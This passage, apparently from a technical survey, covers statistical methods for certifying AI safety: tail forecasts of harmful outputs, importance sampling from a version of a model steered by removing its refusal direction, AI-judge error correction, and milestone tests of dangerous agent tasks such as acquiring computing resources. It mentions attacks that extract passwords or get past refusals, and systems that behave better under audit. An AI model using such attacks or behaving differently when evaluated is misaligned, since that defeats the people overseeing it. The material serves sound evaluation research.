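| Exponential | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Normal | 113% | 105% | 101% |
| Lognormal | 49% | 59% | 71% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The normal and lognormal tails both belong to the Gumbel family, so their forecasts approach the truth as the fitted region moves further into the tail. For the normal tail, the error is small and on the safe side. For the lognormal tail, the forecast is still 29% too low even when the fit uses scores as rare as one in ten billion. The Pareto forecast never improves, because every part of a Pareto tail has the same shape. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026, preprint) gives a general analysis, in which the forecast error for Pareto tails includes a part that stays comparable to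 the random noise at every sample size.

Taking the logarithm would solve this problem, since the log of a Pareto score is exactly exponential. The score $\psi$ is meant to do the same for elicitation probabilities, but whether its tail is exponential depends on the model and the queries.

More data also doesn't help if a tester always fits the line to the top 1% of scores, because her forecast converges to a fixed value that may be wrong, much like a pseudo-true parameter. Fitting the ten highest scores instead avoids this. They make up the top 1% of 1,000 scores but the top 0.01% of 100,000, so the fitted region moves outwards as the sample grows. But ten points give a noisy line however large the sample is. To remove both errors, the number of fitted scores has to grow while their share of the sample shrinks towards zero, and the tail has to belong to the assumed family.

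### Why a good record does not bound false certification

Suppose an evaluator certifies a system whenever the forecast for its worst query is below a limit. She will then certify a system exactly at the limit whenever its forecast is an underestimate. If the 34% rate of underestimates in the experiments on dangerous information applied to that system, she would falsely certify it about a third of the time, compared with 5% for a conventional test.

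The rate is below one half because the method tends to forecast too high. Schwarzer and Niekum trace this to how the method places the highest scores and fits the line. If the tail is exactly exponential and the deployment is 100 times the size of the evaluation set, the average forecast equals the expected worst score of a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This unintended margin shrinks as the evaluation set gets closer in size to the deployment.

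That may explain a surprising result in the multiple-choice experiment by Jones and colleagues. When they raised the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 for a deployment of 90,000, the average forecast error fell from 0.072 to 0.042 orders of magnitude, but the share of underestimates rose from 17.4% to 28.4%. A certificate based on the larger evaluation would therefore have been more likely to understate the risk.

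The evaluator could add her own margin, large enough to have covered 95% of past underestimates. This would limit false certification among systems and queries similar to those in the past record. But a test's level has to hold for every unsafe distribution in its risk model, and the record on dangerous information comes from four models made by one company and queries generated in one way.

The method's earlier tendency to overestimate does not seem to carry over to other queries. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated this probability for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

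Like RoMA's normal curve, the fitted line can miss a rare group of queries entirely. If one query in 10,000 is of an especially risky kind, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of a million queries almost certainly contains some (worked example).

Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, which would break this assumption even if the tail were perfectly straight.

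### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

The forecasts need an elicitation probability for each query, which is hard to measure for realistic harms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues showed how many harmful answers can be missed by checking only one reply per request. They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

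They then estimated the same probabilities from far fewer replies by importance sampling. This means sampling from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then correcting for the change. The researchers partly removed from a model's internal activations the pattern associated with refusing, which produced an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. If $P(x)$ is the probability of reply $x$ under the original model, $Q(x)$ is its probability under the version sampled, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies is

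$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original therefore counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased (its expected value is the true probability) as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. It requires no assumption about the shape of the tail.

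Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies are enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 directly sampled replies would include no harmful ones 95% of the time (worked example). The comparison excludes queries for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful reply, so it does not test the smallest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

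An unbiased estimate can also be far too low in almost every sample. Suppose the original model gives some harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, but the version steered to be unsafe happens to give it with probability only 1 in a million. About 99.95% of samples of 500 replies from the steered version would not include it. In the remaining samples, each occurrence adds 0.2 to the estimate, which keeps the average correct (worked example).

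To guard against this, the researchers can mix the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version at each token (a unit of generated text). With a mixing weight of $\alpha$ and a reply of $T$ tokens, this guarantees only that $P(x)/Q(x)$ is at most $\alpha^{-T}$, which is enormous for a long reply. Choosing between the two models once per reply, with probability $\alpha$ for the original, would cap the ratio at $1/\alpha$. The estimate would then be an average of bounded quantities, so a tester could calculate an exact margin of error.

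The method assesses one query at a time, and small changes to a query can greatly change the estimated probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. With the model Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated harm probability of about one in a million, while its worst paraphrase had an estimated probability of 19%.

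To predict risk on unseen queries, they randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and the rest to a deployment set. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of evaluation queries with a harm probability of at most $\tau$. The estimated probability that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

The predictions agreed well with results on the deployment set. But if the researchers split individual paraphrases between the evaluation and deployment sets, as their description suggests, almost every request had versions in both. That would make prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of request.

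The formula avoids the straight-line assumption, but its estimate uses only the evaluation set. If none of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau)=1$ and the estimated risk is zero for any $n$. Even with independent queries, that result is compatible at the 5% level with a true share of 0.13%, and at that share at least one of the 5,400 deployment queries would almost certainly exceed $\tau$ (worked example). Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed per query, but a certificate about all queries still requires enough queries. Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals.

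### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method can reliably forecast the rare scores from common queries alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, fit the line to scores from the first, and measure its error in predicting the highest scores in the second. They train the model to reduce that error.

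A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of the harmful behaviour rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by using a task's training signal only when following it would lower that task's risk score.

The researchers tested it on a password game, in which a model must keep a password secret from users who try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords not used in training, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly to leak less reduced the error by a factor of less than 6, although both kinds of training lowered the highest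 leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

The advantage was smaller in a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, about as much as it did from training for better performance alone. A version of the method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

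These results extrapolate by a factor of about 8 to 20, much less than the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. The training brings the tail closer to the shape that the forecast assumes, but it cannot ensure that shape for kinds of query missing from the training. It also optimises the model against the score the evaluator will use, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that this may make the score a worse measure of safety. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

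The training also needs sets of scored tasks as large as a deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful to a developer who must make many forecasts from small evaluation sets. A developer who wants one certificate and already has that many scored queries from the relevant deployment can count the failures directly.

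## Counting failures through an AI judge

People are slow at deciding which answers count as harmful, so developers often use a second language model, called an AI judge. A judge that misses harmful answers makes a system look safer than it is. If it misses four in ten, a system with a true failure rate of 1% appears to fail 0.6% of the time, and it passes the 299-trial zero-failure test 17% of the time instead of 5% (worked example). The risk model therefore has to account for the judge's errors as well as the system's failures.

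### Translating the risk limit

In *Noisy but Valid*, from January 2026, Feng and colleagues describe the judge by two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags a harmful answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a harmless one. If the system's true rate of harm is $p$, the judge flags a share

$$q=\mathrm{TPR}\times p+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-p).$$

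If the judge's TPR is higher than its FPR, the flag rate $q$ rises with the harm rate $p$, so a limit of $p_0$ on the harm rate becomes a limit of $q_0=\mathrm{TPR}\,p_0+\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p_0)$ on the flag rate. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 5% and a harm limit of 5%, the flag limit is 9.25%, and just over half the flags at that limit are false alarms.

Solving the equation for $p$ gives $(q-\mathrm{FPR})/(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence from an imperfect test.

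The certification test has four steps:

1. People label a small random sample of answers, and the judge labels the same ones. The estimated TPR is the share of the $n_1$ harmful answers that the judge flagged, and the estimated FPR is the share of the $n_0$ harmless ones.
2. The judge alone labels a much larger sample of $n_J$ answers and flags a share $\hat q$.
3. The tester puts the estimated TPR and FPR into the formula for $q_0$ to get an estimated judged limit, $\hat q_0$.
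4. She certifies the system if $\hat q$ is below

$$\hat q_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat q_0(1-\hat q_0)}{n_J}+p_0^2\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}}(1-\widehat{\mathrm{TPR}})}{n_1}+(1-p_0)^2\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}}(1-\widehat{\mathrm{FPR}})}{n_0}} .$$

The three terms under the root are the sampling variances from the share flagged, the TPR and the FPR. Suppose people label 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, and the judge labels 10,000. If the estimates match the rates above, the critical value is about 8.0%. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from the FPR, so even unlimited judge-labelled answers would raise the critical value only to 8.1% (worked example).

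### Is the error control exact?

The theorem behind Feng and colleagues' claim of finite-sample control bounds the probability of false certification by

$$\alpha+O\!\left(n_J^{-1/2}+n_1^{-1/2}+n_0^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the level. The second part shrinks as all three counts grow, but the theorem doesn't say how large it is for any given sample. The proof approximates the standard error with a Taylor expansion, then applies the Berry–Esseen inequality, which limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a normal curve. This is a large-sample guarantee with a known rate of convergence, not exact control at 5%.

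The gap can be large. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm and catches 90% of harmful answers, and the human-labelled set contains 20 harmful answers. The judge catches all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. When it does, the estimated TPR is 100% with an estimated variance of zero, and given enough judge-labelled answers, the test certifies a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. With 100 harmful answers, the false certification rate is still about 12%, and with 1,000 it is about 6% (worked example). Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may lose precision with fewer than five human-labelled answers or when failures are rare, but in this example it fails with far more data than that.

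They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which are exact confidence limits for a proportion, as a future improvement. A tester could calculate lower bounds for the TPR and FPR and an upper bound for the share flagged, each with a one-in-sixty chance of being wrong. The tester would certify only if the upper bound fell below the judged limit implied by the two lower bounds. The chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 5%, so the test would be exact for independent answers, but less powerful.

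The 5% is also an average over possible human-labelled sets. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a hate-speech classifier was wrong 41% of the time, above the limit of 30%. In one set of 25 human-labelled tweets, the judge flagged all eight of the classifier's errors and nine of its 17 correct answers. This put the estimated FPR at 53% and the judged limit at 67%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large sample, so the test certified the classifier. But if that FPR were right, the judge would flag about 53% of even a perfect classifier's answers, so the 44.7% flag rate was a sign that the estimate was wrong. The test does not check for this. A developer who reuses one unlucky human-labelled set for many systems can get a false certificate for all of them.

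### When a judge helps

The second main theorem concerns power. Up to a similar error term, the probability of certifying a safe system is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(p_0-p)-1.645\,\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}\right),$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the square root in the critical value, calculated at the true rates, and $\sigma_1$ is the same with $q$ in place of $q_0$. A judge that can barely distinguish harmful from harmless answers shrinks the first term in the numerator. More judge-labelled answers reduce $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$, but only down to the part that comes from the human-labelled set. For this reason, the test always has less power than one that knows the TPR and FPR exactly, a difference that Feng and colleagues call the oracle gap.

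Using a judge can make certification harder. In the example with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the judge-based test certifies a system with a true harm rate of 3% about 72% of the time, or 78% with unlimited judge labels. A tester who ignored the judge and certified whenever people found at most 38 harmful answers among the 1,000 would certify this system about 94% of the time (worked example). The judge-based test does worse because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge and doesn't use them to estimate the system's rate of harm directly.

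Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the judge improves power if and only if

$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2>\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[\frac{p_0^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{p}+\frac{(1-p_0)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{1-p}\right].$$

In the example, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.78, so the judge does not help. With the same TPR, it would help only if its FPR were below about 1.7%. But if the limit is 25% and the true rate is 15%, the right side falls to 0.54 and the original judge is good enough (worked example). False alarms matter more when harm is rare, because nearly all the answers are then harmless.

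The experiments mostly concern common failures. The simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, and repeated each test 1,000 times. With a TPR of 95%, false certification stayed below 5% as the FPR rose from 5% to at least 70%. At an FPR of 50%, the test had no more power than human labels alone. The researchers then tested small language models that classify toxic comments and hate speech. They also tested answers from Alpaca-7B in SafeRLHF, a dataset with human safety labels. They report that false certification again stayed within 5% and that good judges improved power. In every trial, they drew the human-labelled and judge-labelled sets from the same dataset, so the experiments don't show what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the two.

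### When the judge's error rates change

Suppose that the TPR is 90% on the human-labelled answers but only 60% on the system being certified, perhaps because that system expresses harmful advice more subtly. The FPR is 5% on both. A system with a true rate of 7% is unsafe at a limit of 5%, but the judge flags only

$$0.6\times0.07+0.05\times0.93=8.85\%$$

of its answers, below the judged limit of 9.25%. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the test certifies this system about 13% of the time, compared with less than 0.01% if the TPR were still 90%. With ten times as much data of both kinds, the rate is about 51%, and with a hundred times as much it is over 99.9% (worked example). If only the judge-labelled set grows, the rate settles near 14%, because uncertainty about the judge keeps the margin wide.

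A fall in false alarms can cause the same error. If the TPR stays at 90% but the FPR drops from 5% to 3%, the judge flags 9.09% of the 7% system's answers, and the test again certifies the system in the long run. Although the judge has become more accurate, the tester still assumes a 5% FPR and so attributes too many flags to false alarms.

Each kind of error therefore needs different data:

| Source of error | What reduces it |
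|---|---|
| Chance variation in the share flagged | More judge-labelled answers |
| Chance variation in the estimated TPR | More human-labelled harmful answers |
| Chance variation in the estimated FPR | More human-labelled harmless answers |
| The judge's error rates differ on the evaluated system | Human labels on a random sample of that system's answers |

Reusing old labels avoids the expense of labelling new answers for every system. With old labels, the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) can remain valid when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is truly good. Fiedler found that this condition can fail badly in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a May 2026 preprint. He used two AI judges to mark answers to biology questions from two small language models,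 Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For one of the judges, this difference was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, that judge's estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges' quality did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind. These results compare accuracy and don't certify safety, but a safety certificate that reuses error rates from another system also assumes that the rates are the same for both systems.

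Feng and colleagues also consider letting the tester restrict the TPR and FPR to a range based on her prior beliefs. This raises the test's power when the range is right, but they warn that if the true TPR is below the range, the false certification rate may exceed the stated level.

### Using the judge only to reduce variance

Prediction-powered inference uses a judge without modelling its errors. Let $\hat h$ be the share of human-labelled answers that people found harmful, and $\hat q_h$ the share of those same answers that the judge flagged. The estimated risk is

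$$\hat p=\hat h+\lambda(\hat q-\hat q_h),$$

where $\lambda$ is a weight. If both sets of answers come from the same population, $\hat q$ and $\hat q_h$ have the same expected value, so the correction averages zero for any fixed $\lambda$. A poor judge can make the estimate noisier, but not biased. A good judge reduces the noise, because when the human-labelled sample happens to contain unusually many harmful answers, $\hat q_h$ tends to be high as well, and the correction lowers the estimate.

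The original method fixes $\lambda$ at 1. With the judge from the earlier example, a true rate of 3% and unlimited judge labels, the variance is then 70% higher than with human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, sets $\lambda$ to the value that minimises the variance. Here that value is about 0.35, and the variance is 30% lower than with human labels alone, the same reduction as from collecting 43% more human labels (worked example). Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that prediction-powered tests usually had more power than their own tests, especially with poor judges.

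However, the two approaches differ less in robustness than this suggests. If the human-labelled answers are a random sample from the system being certified, the equation for $q$ is the law of total probability, so it is correct for any judge. The judge model can fail only when the labels come from somewhere else, and prediction-powered estimates can fail then too. In a worked example, the labels come from an older system with a true rate of 2%, the new system's rate is 7%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both systems. Feng and colleagues' formula recovers the 7%, but the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of 0.35 converges to 3.5%, which would certify the new system at a limit of 5%.

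Fiedler also applied PPI++ using separately labelled answers from each model, and it correctly put Gemma ahead in the biology comparison. But its estimates of the lead ranged from 13 to 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value. He warns that a mismatch between the labelled and evaluated answers can bias this method too.

### An adaptive test with an exact guarantee

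Prediction-powered tests often use a normal approximation as well. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, avoid it with a method called R-AutoEval+. It processes the human-labelled answers one at a time and combines each with a fresh batch of answers that only the judge has labelled:

$$x_i=h_i+\rho\,(\bar j_i-j_i).$$

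Here $h_i$ is 1 if the person found answer $i$ harmful and 0 otherwise, $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on the same answer, $\bar j_i$ is the judge's average verdict on the batch, and $\rho$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The expected value of $x_i$ equals the true risk, whichever judge is used.

The test multiplies factors of the form $1-\lambda_i(x_i-p_0)$, where $\lambda_i$ is now the size of a bet. Each bet depends only on earlier answers and is small enough to keep the factor non-negative. For an unsafe system, the expected value of each factor is at most 1, so the product is an e-value. Certifying when the product reaches 20 keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe system at or below 5% for any number of answers, without relying on a normal approximation.

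The best $\rho$ depends on the judge's quality, which the tester doesn't know in advance. R-AutoEval+ therefore tries several weights, ten in the main experiments, and averages their e-values. The average is also an e-value, and with ten weights it is at least a tenth of the largest one, which limits the loss from not knowing the best weight. In a simulation with a true risk of 10% and a limit of 12%, the method shifted towards a weight of about 0.9 when the judge agreed with people 99% of the time, about 0.5 at 90% agreement, and 0 at 70%.

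Park, Zecchin and Simeone prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more human labels than the best of its candidate weights, but only in the limit as the level approaches zero. At a level of 5%, the guarantee against false certification is exact, but the saving in labels is not guaranteed. They tested the method on choosing compressed versions of a language model and on choosing prompts, not on safety. In the first task, it selected the smallest model whose performance dropped by no more than 10%, using 100 to 300 human-labelled examples. It selected smaller models than human labels alone did when the judge was good, and did about as well when the judge was poor.

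For rare harms, no such method can greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are harmful in a way the judge cannot detect, so the judge flags them as often as harmless ones. Only the human labels can then distinguish this system from a harmless one, so the earlier bound for rare failing groups applies to them. A test that certifies the harmless system 80% of the time needs at least 276 human labels at a limit of 1% harmful answers, and 2,772 at a limit of 0.1%, however many answers the judge labels (worked example). A tester can use fewer only by making an assumption about which harms the judge detects, and the error guarantee then depends on that assumption.

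R-AutoEval+ also assumes that answers are independent and that both the human-labelled and judge-labelled answers represent the population the certificate covers. Suppose a system causes harm in 3% of English conversations and 23% of others, and a fifth of its conversations are not in English. Its overall rate is then 7%. If the human reviewers read only English and the judge flags the same share of answers in every language, $x_i$ averages 3%. With enough data, the test will certify the system at a limit of 5% (worked example).

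## Dangerous tasks with several steps

Some harms require a series of actions rather than a single answer. A developer may want to show that an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and use other tools) cannot complete a dangerous task, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Completing the task is the harm, so a failed attempt is evidence of safety. The risk is the probability that the agent completes the task within a given number of attempts.

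### Testing one milestone at a time

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method. A tester divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each one, she prepares a starting state in which the earlier milestones are already complete, and she runs the agent from that state several times. Multiplying the success rates gives an estimate for the whole task:

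$$P(\text{complete})=P(M_1)\,P(M_2\mid M_1)\cdots P(M_k\mid M_{k-1}),$$

where $M_i$ means that the agent passes milestone $i$.

For example, an agent that passes each of four milestones 10% of the time completes the task in one run in 10,000. A hundred complete runs would almost certainly contain no success, whereas a hundred tests of each milestone would produce about ten successes each. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that the product of the measured milestone pass rates never has a higher variance than the success rate in the same number of complete runs, provided that every successful run passes the milestones in order.

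If the agent never passes a milestone, Phuong and colleagues bring in an expert. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it gives them, and the expert picks the first that would make progress. Picking the action ranked $i$ multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. Højmark and colleagues point out that this factor is at most one half, even when nearly every proposed action would work. For example, an agent that could easily complete a task of ten such steps would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024. In their experiments, the expert-based estimates had little correlation with the true success rates and were consistently too low, which for a dangerous task makes the agent look safer than it is.

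### What a failed attempt erases

A tester can also use a record of no successes directly, without an expert. In the October 2026 preprint *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues call such a record a clean sheet and ask what it proves about a campaign in which the agent has a budget of $B$ attempts, each at one milestone. The answer depends on the reset rule, which describes how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under full reset, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, while under full retention it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.

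Let $p_i$ be the probability of success at milestone $i$, and let $V_B$ be the probability of completing all $k$ milestones within the budget. Under full reset, the agent needs $k$ successes in a row. That row can end at any attempt from $k$ to $B$, which gives $B-k+1$ possible positions, and the probability of a successful row at any one position is at most $p_1p_2\cdots p_k$. Adding these probabilities gives

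$$V_B\le(B-k+1)\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k .$$

Under full retention, the $k$ successes can fall on any $k$ of the $B$ attempts, so

$$V_B\le\binom{B}{k}\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k .$$

Suppose an agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones, the risk limit is 1%, and the level is 2.5% (97.5% confidence). The tester can certify a budget of attempts if every agent whose risk exceeds 1% on that budget would fail all 40 runs less than 2.5% of the time. Among agents that would fail all 40 at least 2.5% of the time, the product of the four pass probabilities is largest when each is 8.81%, which makes the product about 0.00006. A 1% limit therefore allows 166 positions where four straight passes could start, so the tester can certify 169 attempts under full reset. A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185. Under full retention, the tester can certify only 10 attempts from the same results. An agent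 that passed each milestone 8.81% of the time and kept its progress would complete the task within 169 attempts more than 99.9% of the time (worked example).

Collecting more data widens the gap between the two rules, as these budgets from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show:

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified under full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
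| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

A tester who assumes the wrong reset rule can lose the error guarantee almost completely. Suppose she assumes full reset and certifies 169 attempts, but the agent keeps its progress. An agent with a risk of exactly 1% over those attempts passes each milestone only about 0.49% of the time, so it fails every run in 82% of evaluations instead of 2.5%. If she does 40 runs per milestone and certifies the 37,061 attempts in the table, the false certification rate rises to 99.6%. Extra runs help only if she still certifies just 169 attempts, and she would then need 188 failed runs at each milestone to reduce the rate to 2.5% (worked example).

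Many tasks have checkpoints that save some of the progress, so they fall between these two rules. If checkpoints divide the task into $a$ segments, and a failure erases only the current segment, the number of possible positions is $\binom{B-k+a}{a}$. With one checkpoint halfway through the four milestones, a clean record of ten runs at each milestone certifies 20 attempts by this bound (worked example).

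The longest segments matter most when the agent has many attempts. If it passes each milestone with probability $p$, a segment of $\ell$ milestones takes about $p^{-\ell}$ attempts, so the agent may be nearly certain to finish the short segments while the long ones remain difficult. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, in the limit of rare successes and many attempts, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the milestones in the difficult segments and spends almost none on the others. The number of runs needed also depends on the reset rule. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester needs about 1,200 failed runs under full reset and 16 million under full retention.

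### A published clean sheet

The record of ten failed runs at each of four milestones comes from Phuong and colleagues' evaluation of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. On one task, neither model passed any milestone without help. Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the probability that one complete trial succeeds. The limit is Bayesian, so it describes what to believe after seeing the data, given a prior. It does not limit how often a testing procedure issues false certificates, and they gave no guarantee about repeated attempts.

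Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what this record would certify, assuming that the number of runs was fixed in advance, that the runs at each milestone were independent with a constant success rate, and that a deployed agent would follow the same chain of milestones with success rates no higher than those in the test. The result is 169 attempts by the simple bound, 185 by the computer-assisted one, or 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Counted in complete trials, each running until the first failure or until completion, the figure is 166. They say explicitly that this is not a finding about the two models, because the evaluation did not test these conditions.

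### The cap on success after every history

The bounds allow the agent to change its strategy, use its memory and receive guidance from a user. But on every attempt, and not just on average, the probability of success given everything that has happened in the campaign so far must be no higher than the rate for that milestone in the test.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show why multiplying the pass rates for each milestone can underestimate the risk. In their example, a hidden factor, such as a way of phrasing the request that gets past the model's refusals, is present in a share $r$ of campaigns. Every attempt succeeds when the factor is present and fails when it is absent. If each test starts a fresh campaign, the agent passes each milestone with probability $r$. For a task with two milestones and a budget of two attempts, multiplying gives $r^2$, but the true probability of completing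 the task is $r$. At $r=0.1$, the agent completes the task 10% of the time instead of the predicted 1%.

More tests of single milestones cannot reveal this error, just as more audit trials cannot reveal that a system behaves better under audit. An agent with independent steps and a 10% success rate at each produces test results with exactly the same distribution. Any test based on these results therefore certifies both agents equally often, although only the independent agent is safe at a risk limit of 5%.

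A weaker hidden factor can still cause a large error. Suppose an agent passes each milestone 40% of the time in a quarter of campaigns and never in the rest, so its average rate is 10%. It passes four milestones in a row with probability 0.64%, but multiplying the four average rates gives 0.01%. Only campaigns in the first group reach the later milestones, so the success rate there is 40% rather than the 10% measured by testing each milestone separately.

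An agent can also exceed the cap by learning from its mistakes. If it keeps notes on what went wrong, its fiftieth attempt may be more likely to succeed than its first. A test that always starts with an empty memory measures only the chance of success on a first attempt.

Testing milestones separately takes fewer tests mainly because of the cap. Without it, a tester who knows only the success rate of each step can conclude only that the probability of completing one run is no higher than the lowest of those rates. Ten failed tests at each of four milestones then put an upper limit of 8.8% on this probability, the same limit as 40 failed runs of the whole task. To certify a single run at a limit of 1%, she needs 368 failed tests without the cap and 12 with it (worked example).

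### Prepared states and other routes

The tester must also assume that her prepared states represent the situations the agent would reach in deployment, and that the agent cannot skip a milestone or take a different route. Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten harmless tasks in programming, logic and mathematics, comparing its estimates with the success rate in 100 complete runs of each task. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When they graded only the final answer, the success rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method systematically underestimated it.

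The agents had reached the right answer without following the planned milestones. The researchers had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the previous one, which should have favoured the method, and they expect a larger error on open-ended tasks. For a dangerous task, the final outcome matters, so the success rate of the planned route is the wrong quantity to measure if other routes exist. More tests would only narrow the interval around that rate.

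The researchers started later milestones from states that the agent had reached in its own successful runs, so this experiment provides little evidence about states prepared by people. Starting from such states can also reduce the hidden-factor problem. In the example with $r=0.1$, if the tester continues each campaign that passed the first milestone with its history intact, the agent always passes the second, and the product is 10%, which is correct.

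However, she can't do this if the agent has never reached the first milestone, because she then has no states that the agent produced itself to compare with the prepared ones. An agent may find it harder to continue from someone else's unfinished work than from its own, in which case the prepared tests would understate the risk. If the prepared states are easier to continue from, the tests would overstate it.

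### Combining steps without assuming independence

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, an August 2026 preprint, propose bounds that hold however the steps depend on one another. They study systems of several agents in which success is desirable. If two steps have success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both succeed is

$$p_1p_2+\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,h_2),$$

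where $h_i$ is 1 if step $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. When steps tend to succeed together, the covariance is positive and the product is too low. That is a cautious error for an operator who wants the whole system to work, but a dangerous one for a tester who wants to show that an agent cannot complete a harmful task.

In Bhardwaj and colleagues' main experiment, two copies of the model Mistral Small worked in sequence on each of 6,000 retail and financial tasks. The first copy succeeded on about 61% of the tasks and the second on about 63%. If the steps were independent, both would have succeeded on 38% of the tasks, but both succeeded on 60%. When a model from another company took the second step, both still succeeded on 58%, compared with 39% if the steps were independent (calculated from the published counts). Errors passed from the first agent to the second can explain part of this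 dependence, but it also appeared when agents worked on the same task separately. The researchers expect similar dependence in other kinds of task but make no claim about its size.

For $m$ steps with known success rates, and no assumption about dependence, the probability that all succeed satisfies

$$\max\!\Big(0,\sum_{i=1}^m p_i-(m-1)\Big)\le P(\text{all succeed})\le\min_i p_i .$$

An operator who needs a reliable system uses the lower end of the range, which is zero for four steps that each succeed 75% of the time, while someone testing a dangerous task uses the upper end.

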